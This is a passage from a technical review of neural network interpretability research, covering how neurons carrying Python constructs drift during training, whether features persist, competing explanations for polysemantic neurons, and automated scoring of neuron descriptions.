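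Some turnover would appear even if the model hadn't changed, because a different sample of prompts would give a slightly different set of carriers. To measure this noise, Wilam generated all the prompts twice and compared the two resulting sets at the same checkpoint. The two sets shared 84% of their members, so noise accounts for about 16 percentage points of turnover. If 46% of a construct's carriers are missing at a later checkpoint, only 30 percentage points count as change in the model.

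### Behaviour settles but the carriers don't

Wilam could measure how well the model had learned a construct only where Python's grammar largely determines what comes next, such as the colon after "for x in y". This was possible for 16 of the 169 constructs. The model's loss at these positions stopped falling within the first 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. After that, 20 of the 24 series of measurements stayed flat, 4 rose and none fell.

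To measure how much the model relied on the current carriers, Wilam deleted them and compared the rise in loss with the rise from deleting a random set of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats at 4.19 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. A nat is the unit of loss computed with natural logarithms. If the model gave the right token a probability of 90%, an extra loss of 0.06 nats would reduce this to about 85%, 0.25 nats to about 70%, and 0.40 nats to about 60%.

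Wilam concludes that reliance grew throughout training, but the evidence for growth after 84 billion tokens is not strong. The 95% intervals for the last two figures run from 0.03 to 0.66 and from 0.10 to 0.70, so they overlap almost entirely. At both points, deleting the carriers did more damage than any of 320 random deletions for 8 of 16 constructs.

For all 169 constructs, the set of carriers was still changing at the last checkpoint, though more slowly than earlier in training. Over a gap of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover beyond the noise fell from 40% after 84 billion tokens to 30% near the end of training, which was still about twice the noise.

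By the end, only 14% of the carriers from 84 billion tokens were still carriers. Deleting all the old carriers raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than deleting random neurons, with an interval that includes zero. Deleting the current carriers had a clearly larger effect, so most of the function seems to have moved to other neurons. Even so, a simple classifier could identify a construct from the model's activations almost perfectly at every trained checkpoint where Wilam tried it.

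This contradicted Wilam's prediction, made before looking at the data, that the carriers of most constructs would stop changing at some point in the two trillion tokens. Several more detailed predictions about when they would stop became impossible to test.

However, Wilam changed its rule for detecting settling after the data came in. Under the original rule, twelve constructs counted as settled, all at the same checkpoint near the end of training. Checkpoints near the end can be compared only with close neighbours, and fewer carriers change over a shorter gap, so the twelve only appeared to settle. Wilam therefore made the rule stricter and tested it by adding artificial settling to the data. The new rule detected about 99% of abrupt settling at any point from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected gradual settling up to about 500 billion tokens but missed every case at 1 trillion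 or later, so the carriers may have been settling slowly towards the end.

### Neurons that leave and return

A neuron that leaves a construct's carrier set often comes back. In 57% of about 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, the neuron later returned to the same set. Of the other neurons outside the set at the same moment, only 17% later entered it. The median absence was 10,000 training steps.

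In 92.5% of departures from the top 5%, the neuron's response had fallen by more than the noise, and these neurons returned at a similarly high rate. Some neurons might still leave and return only because their response is close to the cut-off, since about a third of those that had left were still in the top 10%. The set as a whole never returned to an earlier state. For 167 constructs, the set at each checkpoint was always most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of neurons that can carry the construct, with a changing sample of them doing so at any one time.

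The change is partly systematic. OpenCoder has different tokens for "for" at the start of a line and "for" after an indent. The overlap between the two tokens' carrier sets rose from 44% of the maximum that noise would allow at the first checkpoint to 59% by the end. It rose for all twelve keywords of this kind, so the carriers came to depend less on the particular token and more on its role in the program.

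### Why the carriers might keep changing

Wilam considers five possible causes, in a discussion written after the data were in:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Random diffusion: noise in gradient descent moves the weights in directions that don't affect the loss | Successive changes to the weights look largely random | The change slows although the learning rate is constant, and it is no slower for common constructs |
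| Displacement: other constructs take over the neurons | Turnover is very slightly higher where other constructs' sets grow | Neurons that belong to many sets change least |
| Branching: a neuron's response spreads to related meanings and weakens for the original one | None, after a correction for the make-up of the prompts | Departing neurons take up related constructs no more often than others |
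| Equivalent solutions: many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training drifts among them | Behaviour stays stable, neurons return, and the weights stay in a limited region | None in these data |
| Weight decay: it moves weights even when the gradient is zero | It may contribute | The weights grew by more than 80%, and decay is probably only a small part of each step |

The evidence about diffusion comes from how far the weights moved. If every step had the same size and an independent random direction, a weight's distance from its starting point would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would move it about 100 step-lengths. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved 65% of the distance expected from such a random walk over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, but only 30% late in training, which means that successive steps increasingly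 cancelled each other out.

Wilam favours a combined explanation in which random noise moves the weights around within a region of equivalent solutions, and this region narrows over time. This is plausible, but the data are only a weak test of it. The explanation is meant to account for stable behaviour with changing neurons, so that pattern gives it little independent support. It also doesn't explain why the region narrows.

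A theory of drift in two-layer networks predicts that drift is slower for common inputs, but Wilam found no such relation. The theory also predicts that drift depends on the learning rate. When OpenCoder's developers lowered the learning rate in a short final phase, carrier change slowed for all 169 constructs, but they changed the training data at the same time. Training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, would help separate the explanations.

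The findings also come from one training run of one model, tested on artificial Python prompts. The first checkpoint, at 4.19 billion tokens (0.2% of the way through training), is too late to show how the carriers formed, because every construct already had a well-defined set of them.

### Facts, grammar and the size of the set

*Representational drift in a code model* is the only one of these studies that measures noise with a second set of prompts, but others have also found that important neurons change. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, tested OLMo-7B on 906 short prompts. Many of them ask for facts, such as the capital of a country, and others for things like the first letter of a word. They scored each neuron by how much its output raises the log-probability of the right answer:

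importance = log p(answer | x + the neuron's output) − log p(answer | x)

Here x is the residual stream. If adding the neuron's output raises the probability from 20% to 30%, its importance is log(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41.

The team then compared the most important 1% of neurons at neighbouring checkpoints, dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap peaked at 10.2% after about 70,000 steps and had fallen to 4.9% by 600,000. For sets of equal size, this means that about 19% of the neurons in one set were also in the next at the peak, and about 9% by 600,000 steps, compared with 1% by chance. Turnover in Wilam's sense was therefore above 80%. Some of this turnover could be noise, and the later checkpoints also seem to be further apart, which by itself would lower the overlap.

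The neurons still mattered to the model's answers while they were in the top 1%. Deleting them reduced the share of prompts with the right answer among the model's top ten guesses by an average of 96%. Wang and colleagues don't report the effect of deleting the same number of random neurons, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

Important neurons changed less in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that Wang and colleagues also studied. Each of its MLP blocks consists of 64 smaller blocks, and each token passes through only 8 of them. OLMoE's overlap rose to 44.2% by the end of training, meaning about 61% of the important neurons carried over between the last checkpoints compared. The team attributes the difference to the architecture, but the two models also differed in training data and number of layers, and OLMoE trained on twice as many tokens.

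Research on grammar provides the strongest evidence that neurons in an ordinary transformer can keep their functions. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies how Pythia models choose between singular and plural verbs. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is", even though "cabinet" is singular. Pythia-1B could do this almost perfectly by training step 2,000 of 143,000.

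The team ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice when the model processes the subject ("keys"). They then counted how many of the top neurons it took to account for at least half of the model's preference in each of two tests. In one test, they used mean ablation and measured how much of the preference disappeared. In the other, they substituted the activations from a sentence with the opposite subject ("key" for "keys") and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. In Pythia-1B, the number of neurons fell quickly:

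| Training step | Neurons needed | Also in the previous set | Share of the previous set that had left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | – | – |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 87% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 52% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 5% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 29% |

The last column applies Wilam's measure of turnover to these counts. Turnover is high at first, mainly because the set shrinks. Nearly all the neurons in each smaller set were also in the larger set before it, so the model stopped depending on many neurons without replacing them. In OpenCoder, by contrast, each set of carriers has 7,373 members, so another neuron replaces each one that leaves.

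The same pattern appeared in most of the ten Pythia-410M models that Yao and colleagues studied, each trained from a different seed. The exceptions were two runs in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. Between the last two checkpoints, one kept none of its 12 neurons and the other kept only 1 of 35. A disturbance during training can therefore move a function to new neurons even after it has become concentrated in a few.

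Even the neurons that persisted did not keep exactly the same effect. Attention heads carry information about the subject to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information early in training, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many of the neurons stayed relevant to agreement but began to act through the layer 13 head.

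By the end, a few parts of the model accounted for much of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues identified ten neurons that strengthen the signal for a plural subject, the head in layer 13, and eight later neurons that affect the choice of verb. Replacing only these parts' activations with those from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number moved the model's preference 83% of the way to the other verb, and 82% of the way for sentences adapted from Wikipedia. These parts are not the whole mechanism, and the team chose some of the neurons by hand.

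### Features can persist when neurons change

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) tracks the properties that a network represents instead of its neurons. It uses crosscoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but learn a single dictionary of features for several checkpoints at once. For each input, a feature has one activation for all the checkpoints but a separate output vector for each. The same feature can therefore exist at two checkpoints even if entirely different neurons produce it.

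The team estimated how much deleting each feature would affect the model's choice of verb at each checkpoint, then expressed this as a share of the feature's total effect:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effect| over all checkpoints

In Pythia-1B, one feature responds to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 53% was at 1 billion tokens, 33% at 4 billion and 15% at 286 billion. The shares for a feature that responds to plural nouns for people were 2%, 68% and 30%, and a feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the last checkpoint. Features for particular strings of letters thus gave way to features for grammatical categories. This resembles how OpenCoder's two tokens for "for" came to share more carriers.

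A similar change occurred across languages in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. Early in training, many of its important features responded to only one language. By the end, languages written in the Latin alphabet shared many more important features, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

Bayazit and colleagues describe this as consolidation, although some important features in Pythia-1B still appeared or disappeared between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Most were shared between those two points, and the model did about equally well on the task at both. The method is limited because the team examined only the middle layer, estimated effects from gradients, and labelled the features by hand.

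### Can drift and persistence both be right?

Wilam argues that these results are compatible because they concern different objects. This is convincing for features, because a crosscoder can identify the same feature at two checkpoints whichever neurons produce it. A lasting feature is therefore no evidence that the same neurons kept producing it. The argument also holds for Nordfors's bands, which can stay in place while neurons within a layer change roles. The earlier finding that most universal neurons stay universal concerns a small group selected for having a match in another network, so it provides little evidence about other neurons.

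The contrast with the agreement circuit is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues selected neurons by their effect and kept only as many as they needed, a few dozen out of about 131,000. Wilam selected them by how strongly they respond and always kept 5%. Many of those 7,373 neurons may respond to a construct even though the model's predictions don't depend on them. If so, the large set might keep changing while the few neurons in it that account for most of the effect on predictions stay the same.

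However, nothing in Wilam's data points to such a core. Narrowing the carrier sets to the neurons with the strongest responses, as few as 744, left the relative rate of change almost the same, and no construct's set settled. If there is a stable core, it must be smaller than that or consist of neurons that don't respond especially strongly. Wang and colleagues also selected neurons by their effect when studying facts in OLMo-7B and still found high turnover, though their sets were much larger than the agreement circuit and covered many kinds of prompt.

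The models also differ. Pythia-1B was trained on about 300 billion tokens of general text, and OpenCoder on two trillion tokens that included a great deal of code. Nobody has yet measured both how strongly neurons respond and what effect they have for the same function in one model. Applying the method of Yao and colleagues to OpenCoder's checkpoints would show whether a few neurons stay responsible for a construct while the wider set of neurons that carry it changes.

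## Why does one neuron respond to unrelated things?

Polysemantic neurons are a large part of why many researchers stopped trying to explain networks one neuron at a time. The best-known example is in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier from 2014. One neuron in its later layers responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Listing what each neuron in a network responds to wouldn't explain much if the items on each list were unrelated.

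There are three main explanations, each a claim about how networks learn, and each could be true of some neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so training packs unrelated features together in combinations that rarely interfere. Another possibility is that the random starting weights happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training never separates them. The newest explanation is that a neuron first learns one thing and then extends to related things, until the first and the last look unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

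Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a layer with enough neurons for all its features can still have polysemantic neurons if those features lie along rotated axes. The earlier pair of neurons that computed redness plus roundness and redness minus roundness is an example.

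### Superposition

The idea came from a circuit that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described in *Zoom In*. A neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows in the upper part of its receptive field with wheels in the lower part. It connects strongly to several neurons in the next layer that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than to another dedicated car detector. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" across the dog neurons to save space. Later layers could still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appeared at the same place in a picture.

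In the smallest case of such sharing, one number stores two features. Suppose the number is h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths of the features and are never negative. ReLU(h) then equals f₁ when f₂ is absent, and ReLU(−h) equals f₂ when f₁ is absent. The method fails only when both are present, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each appears independently on 1% of inputs. The ReLU's nonlinearity is essential. Shi and colleagues note that a ReLU can recover both features almost perfectly if they are sparse enough, meaning rarely present, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half of the variation in each.

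Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model to find out when networks choose to share. Its input x is a list of feature values, each of which is usually zero. A matrix W compresses the list into fewer numbers, and the model has to reconstruct the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the loss is averaged over many inputs. With five features and two hidden numbers, how many features the model stored depended on their sparsity. When every feature was always present, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and did not store the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model stored four of them as two pairs of opposites, like f₁ and f₂ above. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a regular pentagon.

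The pentagon works because the network can remove the false readings along the other four directions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present with a value of 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 removes the two small positive readings, and ReLU removes the negative ones. That leaves 0.69 for the right feature, which slightly larger weights can bring back to 1.

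When two features are present, the model's output can be badly wrong. If they are not neighbours on the pentagon, each has a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero, so the model outputs neither. The feature between them has a reading of 0.62, so the model outputs it even though it is absent.

Whether this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, exactly one is present on 4.8% of inputs and two or more on only 0.1%. If each is present on half of the inputs, the figures are 16% and 81%. Sharing does little harm when features are sparse because they rarely interfere, and it lets the model represent three extra features.

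The two hidden numbers in this model are not quite neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on them and the pentagon could have any orientation. But Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with ReLU neurons in its hidden layer to compute absolute values. Each neuron handled one feature when features were common, but neurons became polysemantic when features were sparse.

### Dividing up a limited capacity

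Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as one of budgeting. If Wᵢ is the direction that a layer assigns to feature i, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is 1 if no other feature overlaps with this one, and it falls towards 0 as the overlap increases. In the pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or about 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, which is the most that any arrangement can achieve.

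Only features of intermediate importance should share dimensions. Training should divide capacity among them so that a little more would lower the loss by the same amount for each. A feature should get a whole dimension if added capacity would still lower the loss by more than that amount when the dimension is nearly all its own, and no capacity if even the first bit would lower the loss by less.

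Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, with neurons that square their input. Let vᵢ be the weight, or importance, of feature i, and nᵢ the squared length of Wᵢ. The features are independent and scaled to have a variance of 1. The expected loss is

(k − 1) Σ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where the last sum runs over pairs of different features. The first term is the error in how strongly the network responds to each feature, and the second is the cost of interference. k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. As features become sparser, k rises and interference matters less in comparison.

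A feature gets its own dimension if its importance, v, is above a threshold λ, which depends on the number of neurons. It is not represented if v is below 2λ/(k − 1), where k is the feature's kurtosis. Features between the two thresholds share dimensions. If features are always present and follow a bell curve, k is 3 and the thresholds are equal, so none share. If they are present only 10% of the time, k is 30, and those with v between about 7% and 100% of λ share. The same network would therefore have neurons that each respond to one of the most important features, and polysemantic neurons that respond to several less important ones.

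### Sparse autoencoders as the remedy

If superposition is the right explanation, reading neurons one by one is the wrong method, because the features lie along overlapping directions that no neuron matches. Researchers therefore tried to recover the directions themselves with sparse autoencoders. A typical one takes a layer's activations h and computes

f = ReLU(Eh + c), ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

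where the fⱼ are the strengths of the learned features and the dⱼ are their directions. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + β Σ fⱼ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each input with a few strong features. Ideally, these match the features the network was storing in superposition.

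The approach was attractive because individual neurons seemed hard to interpret. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. The explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

But a sparse autoencoder will produce a dictionary whether or not the network contains one. Two autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn largely different features. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that split one of the network's features into several. They also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. An interpretable dictionary is therefore weak evidence of superposition. These results don't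 refute superposition, though, since a network could store overlapping features that autoencoders fail to find.

### Chance at the start of training

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Superposition, which attributes such mixing to a shortage of neurons, therefore can't explain every case. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) trained small autoencoders with at least as many neurons as features, and some neurons still came to represent two features.

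In one set-up, a penalty on activity causes each feature to end up represented by a single neuron. Every feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Learning to reconstruct the feature increases each weight in proportion to its size, but the penalty reduces them all by the same amount. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.10 and 0.05 to two neurons, and that in one step reconstruction adds 10% while the penalty subtracts 0.007. The larger weight grows to 0.103 and the smaller one shrinks to 0.048. Over many steps, the neuron that started with the largest weight becomes the only one that represents the feature.

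Each feature is in effect assigned to a neuron at random, so two features can share one. With 200 features there are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If there are 1,000 neurons, each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we should expect about 20 shared pairs, even though at least 800 neurons have no feature. The chance that no two features share a neuron is less than one in 100 million. Even with 10,000 neurons, the expected number of shared pairs is about two.

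Roughly half of these feature pairs should separate again. If both features push the neuron in the same direction, each also triggers the output for the other, which increases the loss, so training separates them. If they push it in opposite directions, the false output is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so sharing the neuron doesn't increase the loss and the features can stay together.

This resembles the lottery among frequencies in modular addition. It is less clear how much polysemanticity such accidents explain in large networks. Ordinary training doesn't usually penalise activations, and weight decay shrinks weights in proportion to their size, which wouldn't produce the same competition. But Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can cause accidental sharing even without a penalty on activations.

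### The same loss with clean or mixed neurons

Training settings can matter as much as the number of neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a random matrix and trained a network to recover them. On average, eight features were present at a time. The network had 1,024 ReLU neurons, twice the number of features.

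Jermyn and colleagues measured how selectively a neuron responded by dividing its largest response to a single feature by the sum of its responses to all features, each presented alone. They counted the neuron as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999. Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. With the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. With low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and the researchers could not work out what those networks were doing.

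The clean neurons had negative biases. Because 512 directions can't all be perpendicular in 64 dimensions, a neuron aligned with one feature also receives a little input from others. A negative bias keeps it from firing unless its own feature is present. Jermyn and colleagues could therefore produce clean networks on purpose by starting every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, so the network couldn't learn, but weight decay on the biases gradually brought them close enough to zero for training to begin.

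About 64 highly polysemantic neurons remained even in the most monosemantic networks. Monosemanticity also sometimes affected the loss. When the task was to compute absolute values, more monosemantic networks had lower loss, and a negative starting bias worked reliably only with a high learning rate or little weight decay.

In these networks, the input represented far more features than it had dimensions, but most of the neurons that processed it could still respond to one feature each. A network can therefore have superposition in one part and neurons that are easy to interpret in another.

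### Growth from one meaning to the next

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. Cammarata presents this thesis as a working hypothesis in an informal essay of about 26,000 words. Cammarata uses "clean" to mean that a network's neurons are understandable building blocks, even if they don't each do exactly one thing.

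The essay calls this growth recursive generalization, in which a neuron's new responses develop from earlier ones, like smaller branches growing from a larger one. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find a strange mixture of spelling and meaning.

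Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. This challenges the superposition account, because if the same number of neurons was enough, a shortage can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret. Retraining the original architecture still produced deep layers that were hard to interpret, so better tools for studying neurons can't fully explain the improvement. The result fits the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, in which the way a network was trained determined whether each neuron responded to a single feature. But a changed architecture may also let features pass through the network in new ways that don't take up neurons, which would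 relieve a shortage without adding neurons.

Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly readable. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. If having too few neurons led to superposition, the small versions should have had neurons that responded to both cars and something unrelated.

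*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese account of the essay, describes a more extreme test. Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer has no skip connection, so information couldn't bypass it. The ten neurons stayed interpretable but became broader. One covered curves that ten separate detectors had divided up by angle. The test would be harder to pass in a late layer. A small early layer has natural ways to merge curves at different angles because they are related, but a layer that has to represent teapots, lorries and spiders may not have natural ways to merge those.

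### A second look at cats, cars and dogs

The car-and-cat neuron had seemed not to detect a feature that cats and cars share. *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that if it detected such a feature, such as sleekness, then snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to that account, researchers tried this kind of test and found that only cats and cars activated the neuron.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Gao reports that it also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spray from a fireboat, and that round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress it. The earlier researchers had relied partly on artificial pictures optimised to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. These pictures tend to include whiskers and fur, because the training set contains so many pictures of animals. Cammarata's team instead kept the optimisation close to the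 way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppressed it most.

Unlike a list of cats and cars, the V-shape explanation predicts how the neuron will respond to pictures that weren't used to form it. The explanation would be stronger if someone measured how much of the neuron's activity it accounts for. A neuron could respond weakly to every V shape and much more strongly to cats and cars, and then both descriptions would be partly right.

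Cammarata objects more directly to the original car circuit. If the network had stored "car" among dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that particular combination to recover it, and he says none do. In Gao's account, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. They therefore respond to a car seen from the front, and pass that signal on to neurons that do distinguish cars from dogs. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit in *Zoom In* and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. The observation that gave superposition its name may therefore have been a mistake, though this wouldn't affect the mathematics of the toy models.

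### The audit of a language model

For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so the audit counts each sign, or pole, separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4% were not yet understood. The essay reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

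Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on judgement. The share of neurons that respond to one thing changes with how weak an activation one counts and with what one treats as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The audit tool also labelled this neuron as responding to unrelated things, when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata says that a single score isn't very important and that the essay includes one because early readers wanted a rough figure.

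Counting poles separately also makes the result weaker evidence against superposition than it looks. In the toy example h = f₁ − f₂, a textbook case of superposition, the two features can be completely unrelated, yet each pole has exactly one job and would be counted as a clean result. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, about 81% of neurons have one job on each side, but that figure doesn't show whether the two jobs are related.

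Judging relatedness by eye is also unreliable because, with enough steps, a person can connect almost any two things. Gao illustrates growth with a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. A plausible chain like this, found afterwards, is weak evidence that the neuron grew that way. The case of "iy" is stronger evidence if Cammarata saw the meanings appear in that order during training.

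The essay also seems to conflict with earlier measurements. Gao quotes Cammarata as believing that better models are easier to interpret, but Zimmermann and colleagues found the opposite tendency across 835 image networks. Their score depends on how similar the pictures that most activate a neuron look, so it might be low for a neuron that responds to V shapes on foxes, flames and cars. That would explain some of the disagreement, but it would also mean that the essay uses "interpretable" more broadly than the earlier work did.

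### Reactions

Some researchers called the essay a landmark, while others doubted that it changed much. MIT Technology Review, which interviewed Cammarata, reported several objections, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models and that the essay gives the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the essay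 stretches the word "readable" too far.

Potts is right that much of the evidence is anecdotal, although other people can repeat the experiment with the retrained InceptionV1. Hilton's objection is mostly about a different question, which is how billions of connections between neurons produce an answer. A person could know what every neuron in a model responds to and still understand very little of this. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a reply to the essay, inneratom-ai tries to measure part of this problem and finds that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

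Cammarata accepted that some readers had read too much into the claims and said the news was not a full solution. He also left open how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues published the promised technical results in the companion paper in November.

### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron, when the sharing starts and what happens in a larger network:

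| | Superposition | Chance | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things that share a neuron | Unrelated, rarely present together | Random | Related, directly or through intermediate steps |
| Same network, new seed | Mostly different combinations | Different combinations | Similar combinations wherever a neuron starts from the same thing |
| More neurons | Sharing ends once there is room | Sharing becomes rarer but doesn't disappear | Broad neurons split into narrower ones |
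| Start of the sharing | When features compete for too few neurons | Already favoured by the starting weights | After the neuron has learned its first meaning |
| Use in later layers | Combine neurons to separate the features | Also have to separate the features | Can use what the things have in common |

Some evidence already exists on when sharing starts and how it spreads. In image networks, neurons that changed their concept usually switched to one that looked similar, as growth predicts. But in the code model, Wilam found that neurons that stopped responding to a construct started responding to related constructs no more often than other neurons did.

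The effect of network size is hard to interpret. In most toy models of superposition, the features are unrelated by construction, so a network with too few neurons has no related features to merge. When Elhage and colleagues used features that tended to occur together, pairs of them sometimes collapsed into a single direction that represented what they had in common. The theory that predicts arbitrary sharing among unrelated features therefore also allows a small network to have one neuron for all cars. A network that merged related features first, and combined unrelated ones only when it could merge no more, would fit both accounts.

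Another test is to look at a neuron's output. A transformer neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, so if it fires for two unrelated things, it has to push the model towards both each time, and other neurons have to correct the error. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. This is evidence against the idea that many neurons are shared between arbitrary concepts, whether because of superposition or by chance.

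Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its neurons. Interference would create too much noise if every part of the model used superposition, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. The stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. The model that Geva and colleagues studied had 64 neurons for each dimension of the stream. Linsefors's argument is mainly theoretical, but it would explain why language models can have fairly readable neurons even though they seem to represent far more features than the stream has dimensions.

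The most useful missing experiment is a controlled test of relatedness. Raters could judge how closely two groups of texts are related without knowing whether the groups activate the same neuron or different ones. If growth explains why one neuron responds to both groups, same-neuron pairs should score much higher than the other pairs. If superposition or chance explains it, the scores should differ little, or same-neuron pairs should score lower if training favours combinations that rarely occur together. Repeating the test on models trained from several seeds would show whether the same pairs recur, and checkpoints from the beginning of training would show whether the starting weights already favoured them.

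## How can a description of a neuron be checked?

We need a correct description of a neuron before we can judge whether its meanings are related. Most descriptions are based on a few texts or images that strongly activate the neuron, but people and language models can find a pattern in almost any small set of examples. A better test is whether the description predicts how strongly the neuron activates on inputs that weren't used to write it.

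### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this test. This was the project mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 described every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run 50,000 texts through the small model and show GPT-4 the 20 on which the neuron fires hardest. GPT-4 writes a short description.
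2. Give GPT-4 the description and some texts without their activations. It now acts as a simulator and predicts the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between predicted and real activations. This is the description's score.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "The shop closes on Tuesday evening". The simulator predicts 10 for "Tuesday" and 0 for the other five words. If the real activations are 0, 0, 0, 1, 9 and 2, their correlation with the predictions is 0.97. If the activation on "evening" is 9 instead of 2, the correlation drops to 0.63.

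The results for GPT-2 are now mainly of historical interest. According to OpenAI's summary, descriptions of over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15.

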